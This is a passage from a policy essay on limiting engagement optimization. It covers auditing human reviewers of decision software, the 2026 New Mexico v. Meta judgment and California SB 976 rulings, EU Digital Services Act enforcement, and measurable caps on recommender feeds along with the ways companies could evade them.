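Human review can also bring back prejudice. When judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing algorithm's advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

Unlike people, whose judgments vary, software repeats the same mistake every time. Suppose lenders wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants. If they all rely on one credit score, they all refuse the same 5%. If loan officers decide separately and their errors are independent, a creditworthy applicant who tries three lenders has a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.05³) of being refused by all three. Loan officers share some prejudices, so the real chance would be higher, but this is still a good reason to reserve some decisions for people where many institutions use the same score, as German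 banks do with SCHUFA's. However, a repeated mistake is easier to find than thousands of scattered ones, and one update can correct it.

### Making review real

None of the four laws sets a minimum time per case. A regulator could add one, but a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. A cap on cases per reviewer would be harder to evade. In the example the cap would be 36 a day, so an insurer that wanted to refuse more claims would have to hire more reviewers. The right cap depends on the work, since checking a billing code takes less time than judging whether someone needs surgery.

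Recorded reasons would also help if officials had to give them both when they follow an algorithm and when they override it. Green discusses one remedy that requires officials to explain overrides in writing. This could discourage arbitrary overrides like those of the weaker bail judges, but the labelling experiment suggests that it would also discourage justified ones, because agreeing would take less work than disagreeing. Asking for a short reason either way removes that difference. The reason should mention a fact from the file, or reviewers will soon be pasting the same sentence into every case.

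Auditors could also check how often reviewers agree with the software. Green discusses a test that treats too much agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. In the example, the fall in the override rate from 8% to 0.8% would be a clear warning. But a fixed threshold would be a mistake, because reviewers should rarely override excellent software, and a company could meet any threshold by telling staff to overturn a few cases at random.

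The Dane County trial offers a better method. The auditor hides the software's recommendation in a random sample of cases and compares reviewers' decisions with and without it. If reviewers agree with the software 70% of the time when its advice is hidden and 75% when they can see it, they are mostly deciding for themselves, whereas a rise to 99% would mean they are largely following the software. An auditor could also insert some recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers reject, as long as someone corrects any wrong decisions before they affect anyone.

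Reviewers could also record their own view before seeing the recommendation. This takes more time and doesn't fully prevent deference, since the experts in the pathology experiment did this and still gave up some correct answers. But it leaves a record of each change of mind, which an auditor can compare with the outcome.

Green prefers to put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review that case and approve or reject it. This would take months, which seems reasonable for a tool that influences who goes to jail but excessive for one that sorts appeals against parking fines.

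## How a cap is checked and enforced

An inspector can't see optimization strength directly and has to check something easier to measure, such as hours of use or the presence of a button. These measures can miss what the limit is meant to secure. For example, a doctor's signature on a refused claim shows that a person approved the refusal, but not that anyone read the file. The measures are also proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them too, and a company that works only to satisfy the inspector can meet them while optimizing as hard as before.

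An enforceable limit needs a quantity that an outsider can measure and a threshold that the company and the regulator both know in advance. It also has to hold up in court, and the expected penalty for breaking it has to exceed the profit. Suppose a banned feature earns a company €1 billion a year and the case against the company takes three years. The company earns €3 billion in that time, so a €4 billion fine deters it only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is above 75%.

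In August 2026, judges in New Mexico and California ruled within a day of each other on limits for social media. They disagreed about whether a government may restrict how platforms rank content.

### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023, and Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the case in two parts. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. In May the judge alone heard the claim that Facebook and Instagram are a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the general public. He ruled for the state on 6 August.

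The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) relies heavily on Meta's internal documents. A 2020 presentation had a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions led to less time spent. A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of Instagram's teenage users showed signs of problematic use over one week. In 2023, Meta's researchers wrote that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms". The judge found that Meta had designed features to optimize engagement and that these features harm teenagers.

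The amount of harm was harder to prove. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, used a state survey and published research to estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies don't definitively show that social media causes such harm. The judge found Ward's analysis reasonable. Ward adjusted for other factors that the survey recorded, but a survey can't fully determine whether social media made teenagers unhappy or whether they used it because they were already unhappy. His estimate also covers every social media platform, though the legal test required only that Meta be a substantial contributor to the harm.

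Meta itself had compared its business to a polluting factory. A court may order a factory to stop polluting, it argued, but not to close or to stop production. The judge accepted the comparison. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the harm to children as the pollution. He then went through the state's requests:

| Subject | Decision for users under 18 in New Mexico |
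|---|---|
| Time | At most 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram |
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, except for messages from connected users and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No change |
| Recommendation algorithm | No change |
| Independent monitor | Refused; Meta reports to the court every six months |

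Meta must also pay $567 million into a fund for treatment, screening and education. The measures last five years.

The judge gave no reason for choosing 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The limit would mainly affect the heaviest users. A teenager who spends two and a half hours a day on the apps would not reach it. Meta's data showed that the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there. Someone at that level would reach 90 hours on the 19th day and lose access for the rest of the month.

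### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

The judge agreed that recommendations can draw teenagers into harmful loops of similar content. But he called the state's requests about the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought granting them would be like taking over the running of a factory.

Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could optimize for educational goals, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over the long run. These are sensible suggestions for an engineer, but a court order would have to put a number on each, such as how often Meta must ask and how much value is enough.

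The judge also thought that an order to change the algorithm would probably violate two laws. The First Amendment protects choices about which speech to present, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. He held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability, because the state's claim was about the platforms' design rather than anyone's posts. But he thought that changing the algorithm would directly alter how posts appear. He had the same concern about infinite scroll and autoplay, whereas notifications and like counts leave posts unchanged.

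The judge reasons that a feature can be harmful enough to create liability and still be too close to speech for a court to redesign. This distinction is open to question, because if the design caused the harm and is separate from the posts, changing the design seems the natural remedy.

His last reason was that restricting Meta alone, the only company before the court, might move teenagers to competitors' apps and damage Meta without reducing the harm. In a 2024 survey, more American teenagers used YouTube (73%) and TikTok (57%) every day than Instagram (50%) or Facebook (20%). He concluded that limits on features the whole industry uses should come from legislators or regulators. The 90-hour limit could also send teenagers elsewhere, but it affects far fewer of them than a new feed would.

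The judge rejected the request for a monitor for much the same reason as the request about the algorithm. A pollution inspector measures known substances against set levels, the judge wrote, but the state wanted its monitor to decide both what to measure and what levels to allow. Meta will instead file progress reports with the court. Although Meta writes these reports itself, the public may learn more from them than from the audits under Meta's later settlement with other states, because those audits may stay confidential.

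*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and plans to appeal. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during the appeal. Many of the measures also depend on knowing users' ages, but the judge concluded that federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to check ages by collecting personal data from children under 13.

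### California's case for restricting the feed

California's SB 976 restricts personalized feeds for minors, which the New Mexico judge declined to do by order. As a result, courts in California have had to decide whether such a feed is speech.

NetChoice, the trade group, brought the first challenge. In 2024 Judge Edward Davila, of the federal court in San Jose, left the feed rules in place but blocked the law's limits on notifications at certain hours. The state did not appeal that part, but NetChoice appealed the rest. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that NetChoice could not challenge the feed rules on its members' behalf, because the outcome depends on how each company's algorithm works, and the algorithms differ.

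Nelson reasoned that an algorithm is more likely to count as expression the more it carries out human editorial directions. One that responds only to how people behave online, and gives them what they appear to want, probably does not. The court did rule against one requirement, which hid like counts from minors by default. A like count conveys information, so a ban on showing it depends on the content of the message, and California had less restrictive ways to protect children.

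Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases, with evidence about their systems. Meta (2025) stressed in its complaint that billions of people use its services to share ideas and discuss subjects from politics to public health. On 5 August 2026, the day before the New Mexico judgment, Davila refused to block the feed rules. The decision in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) depends on what each company wants its feed to express. In all three cases the message was roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila, who called the feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", thought the companies make no such judgment, because an algorithm predicts what will keep each person engaged.

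He gave the example of cat videos, which a platform shows a user because the user has watched such videos before, not because its managers think cats are good. When the same platform bans hate speech, people have judged what is acceptable. The Constitution protects that judgment, and SB 976 leaves platforms free to make it.

The companies had two main replies. The first was that moderation and personalization are too closely connected to separate. Davila found that they are separate steps. The company first removes or demotes posts that break its rules, then ranks the rest by predicted engagement. The second was that the companies' employees had chosen to maximize engagement, and that this choice was itself an editorial decision. Davila answered that choosing this goal still leaves the algorithm to select the posts that meet it, and that editorial judgment lies in that selection.

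An appeals court may find that answer hard to defend. An editor who prints whatever sells best is also following readers' tastes, and the First Amendment still protects the newspaper. But that editor has read the stories and could reject one, while nobody at TikTok chooses the next video for a particular teenager. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that content moderation on the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube is protected expression, but it expressly left this question open.

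Under Davila's reasoning, the more purely a feed maximizes predicted engagement, the weaker the company's claim that the feed is speech. A company could strengthen that claim by adding editorial rules to the ranking. Unless the rules were only for show, they might also weaken the pursuit of engagement. Replacing engagement with a better proxy may not strengthen the claim, though. YouTube told the court that its system is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction", but Davila treated its feed the same way as the others.

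### The rights of the people who use the feed

Teenagers have free-speech rights, including a right to receive information. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) explains the Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument that SB 976 violates these rights by taking away tools that young people use to find and share speech. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief to the Ninth Circuit.

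Davila had rejected the companies' version of this argument because SB 976 removes nothing from any platform and minors can still search. The companies answered that search is a poor substitute when there is so much material. YouTube alone hosts 20 billion videos, and someone who doesn't know that a subject exists can't search for it. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, likewise objects that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently. This is a real drawback, but minors can still follow accounts, and the law allows a feed ranked by popularity.

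The state argues that personalized feeds are harmful. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state's October brief calls them "habit-forming, addictive". At a hearing in June, the state also cited a girl who lost consciousness after a video of a "blackout challenge" reached her feed (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). The example is shocking but doesn't fit the law very well, since a popular video of this kind could also appear in a non-personalized feed.

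MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that on 21 August Davila refused to block the feed rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm. The companies then pressed the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). The appeal was still pending in early December.

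### Which limits have survived

For most kinds of limit, the two states have ended up with opposite results:

| Limit for minors | New Mexico's order against Meta | California's SB 976 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized ranking | Refused | Enforceable during the appeal |
| Time | 90 hours a month on two apps | One hour a day on personalized feeds, unless a parent changes it |
| Notifications at certain hours | Blocked by order | Struck from the law for now |
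| Like counts | Hidden by default | Rule probably unconstitutional |
| Private accounts | Required by default | Enforceable |

This is partly because Meta itself had proposed many of New Mexico's measures, including the notification limits. The New Mexico judge also worried about Meta's competitors because his remedy would apply only to Meta, whereas SB 976 covers them all. Neither court has to follow the other.

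California's time limit applies only to the personalized feed, while Virginia's, which a federal judge blocked in February, applied to all use of a covered service, including reading particular people's posts. Davila doesn't regard the personalized feed as the company's speech. If the Ninth Circuit disagrees with him, California's time limit will probably be at risk of being blocked too.

Section 230 may help the companies less than they hoped. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's attempt to use it to stop the states' trial in Oakland (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026)). The court said Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from lawsuits, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Meta settled about two weeks later.

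Some lawyers had expected that if a feed is the platform's own expression, the platform would lose Section 230 protection but have First Amendment protection. In one of the decisions that the New Mexico judge relied on, a federal appeals court allowed claims against TikTok to proceed despite Section 230 because its recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that Davila's ruling casts doubt on whether the First Amendment would protect such recommendations. Under his reasoning, a company could be liable for its recommendations without being able to defend them as speech.

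Under Davila's reasoning, the safest limit restricts what a system may do without specifying what it must promote. He stressed that SB 976 requires no particular message. A law ordering platforms to rank by quality, as Minnesota's HF 4400 would have done, would be harder to defend on this ground.

### The European route

The European Union starts with a general duty rather than a numerical limit. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and Article 35 lists changes to recommender systems among the ways to reduce them. The New Mexico judge would probably have found this duty too vague for a court order, but the European Commission can make it more specific case by case.

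The act also lets outsiders examine platforms. Platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works, and inspect a company's premises. Under Article 40, approved researchers can obtain internal data to study systemic risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

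In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. The New Mexico judge had refused to order changes to infinite scroll or the recommender. The Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram in July, and in November it added the finding on TikTok's risk assessment described earlier.

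The method is slow. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and its investigation of Facebook and Instagram that May, and each took about two years to reach a preliminary finding. The companies can then reply, offer commitments or go to court. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which is €6 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. In the example at the start of this section, the company earned €3 billion from the banned feature while the case went on. A €6 billion fine would deter the company if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 50%.

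A company also can't be certain that it has satisfied a general duty. A platform that shortens its sessions by 5% has reduced the risk, but nobody can tell it beforehand whether that is enough. A cautious company therefore has a reason to do more than the minimum, but a less cautious one has a reason to make an inexpensive change and argue for years that it is sufficient.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could add firmer rules. The Commission intends this consumer law to address addictive design and manipulative interfaces, including on services, such as many games, that are too small for the strictest parts of the Digital Services Act. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a ban on the most harmful addictive practices in a non-binding resolution. The Commission's work programme lists the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and the member states would then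 have to agree on a text, which usually takes well over a year.

### What an inspector could measure

Whatever the legal route, someone eventually has to check the system. An inspector could measure at least four things:

| Quantity | What the inspector needs | What a limit on it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | Usage logs and reliable ages | How many choices the system makes |
| Presence of an option | An ordinary account | Ranking for people who choose the option |
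| Ranking weights | The full formula and every later step | How much each prediction counts |
| Distance from a baseline feed | What sampled users saw, and what the baseline would have shown them | Optimization strength |

**Hours** are the easiest to count, but a cap on each person's hours does little to limit the average. Suppose teenagers in New Mexico all use Meta's apps for 60 minutes a day. Meta could nearly triple that to 170 minutes without violating the cap, because each teenager would still use only 85 hours in a 30-day month. An inspector could detect this by asking for the whole distribution of hours, and a regulator could cap the average as well.

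A notification blackout has a similar gap because it limits when notifications are sent but not how many. New Mexico's order allows them for eight hours on a school day. Meta could hold back 30 notifications during school and deliver them all at 3 p.m., when a teenager has the afternoon free. It could also send more alerts about messages, which are exempt. A daily limit on notifications would address the first problem, and a narrow definition of "message" would address the second.

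When a rule requires a platform to offer a feed without profiling, anyone with a phone can check whether the option exists, how many taps it takes to reach and whether the choice lasts. The Dutch court that ruled against Meta did this screen by screen. But a platform can make the option prominent and permanent yet unpleasant to use, for example by filling the feed with a shop's hourly advertisements. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users choose the option and 150 give it up within a week. The company can truthfully report that it complied and that most people who tried the alternative rejected it. To detect this, an inspector would have to compare the two feeds for speed, functions and repeated posts, and ask some of the 150 why they left.

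**Weights.** A company can replace one signal with another that rises and falls with it, so reading the formula is a less direct check than it seems. In the earlier example, a feed chooses between a friend's holiday photos and a stranger's taunt. If a regulator cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 1, the platform can add a new signal, the chance that a user opens the replies, and give it a weight of 5. This chance is 5% for the photos and 25% for the taunt.

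| Scoring rule | Photos | Taunt | Top post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.50 | 0.95 | Taunt |
| Reply weight cut to 1 | 0.32 | 0.14 | Photos |
| The same, plus the new signal | 0.57 | 1.39 | Taunt |

The platform has obeyed the cap on replies, but the taunt is back at the top. A cap on all engagement signals together would be harder to avoid, but the regulator would then have to decide what counts as engagement each time the company invents a signal. Some systems have no signal weights to cap, because a single model learns directly to predict something like session length.

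**Distance from a baseline.** An inspector could instead ignore the formula and examine its output. For each post, the inspector would calculate

multiplier = chance that the feed shows it / chance that the baseline shows it

If no multiplier may exceed 10, the feed's expected hidden harm is at most ten times the baseline's, the same guarantee as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The company may use any signals.

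To test this, the inspector could take one user's feed at one moment and have the platform generate it 1,000 times. If the baseline picks the top post at random from 1,000 eligible posts, each has a 0.1% chance, so no post should come first in more than about 1% of the runs. An ordinary feed ranked by engagement would show the same post first nearly every time and fail. To pass, the platform would have to add real randomness to its ranking.

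A company could still technically meet the cap by choosing which posts count as the pool. Suppose it narrows the 1,000 posts to the 20 most engaging, treats those as the pool, and picks at random from the top ten. Each of the ten is then twice as likely to be shown as in a random pick from the 20, but 100 times as likely as in a random pick from the original 1,000. The rule would therefore have to define the pool, for instance as every recent post from the accounts a user follows. Even then, the platform could change the baseline by persuading people to follow angrier accounts, as X's algorithm led people to follow more activists.

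The inspector would also have to calculate the multiplier for each user separately. Suppose 2% of the posts in everyone's baseline are angry political posts, and the platform shows them only to the people who react most:

| Users | Share of angry posts in the baseline | Share in the actual feed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenth who react most | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| Everyone else | 2% | 0% | 0 |
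| All users together | 2% | 2% | 1 |

An audit of the whole platform would find no amplification of these posts, even though the people most likely to react to them see ten times as many. Meta's settlement and the Digital Services Act set no maximum multiplier, but both give auditors access to internal data, so an auditor could in principle check individual feeds, with safeguards for privacy.

New Mexico's order contains one target relative to a baseline. Meta must measure its detection rate for new images of child sexual abuse and raise it by at least 5% over five years. The judge was willing to order an improvement when he had a quantity and a threshold. But Meta takes the first measurement itself, and a low starting figure would make the target easier to reach.

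A maximum multiplier for feeds would resolve the judge's complaint about vagueness, but not his objection to orders that change how posts appear. It would probably do better under Davila's approach, as long as it applied to every post regardless of subject. A special limit for angry or political posts would depend on their content, so it would face the same strict test that California's rule on like counts failed.
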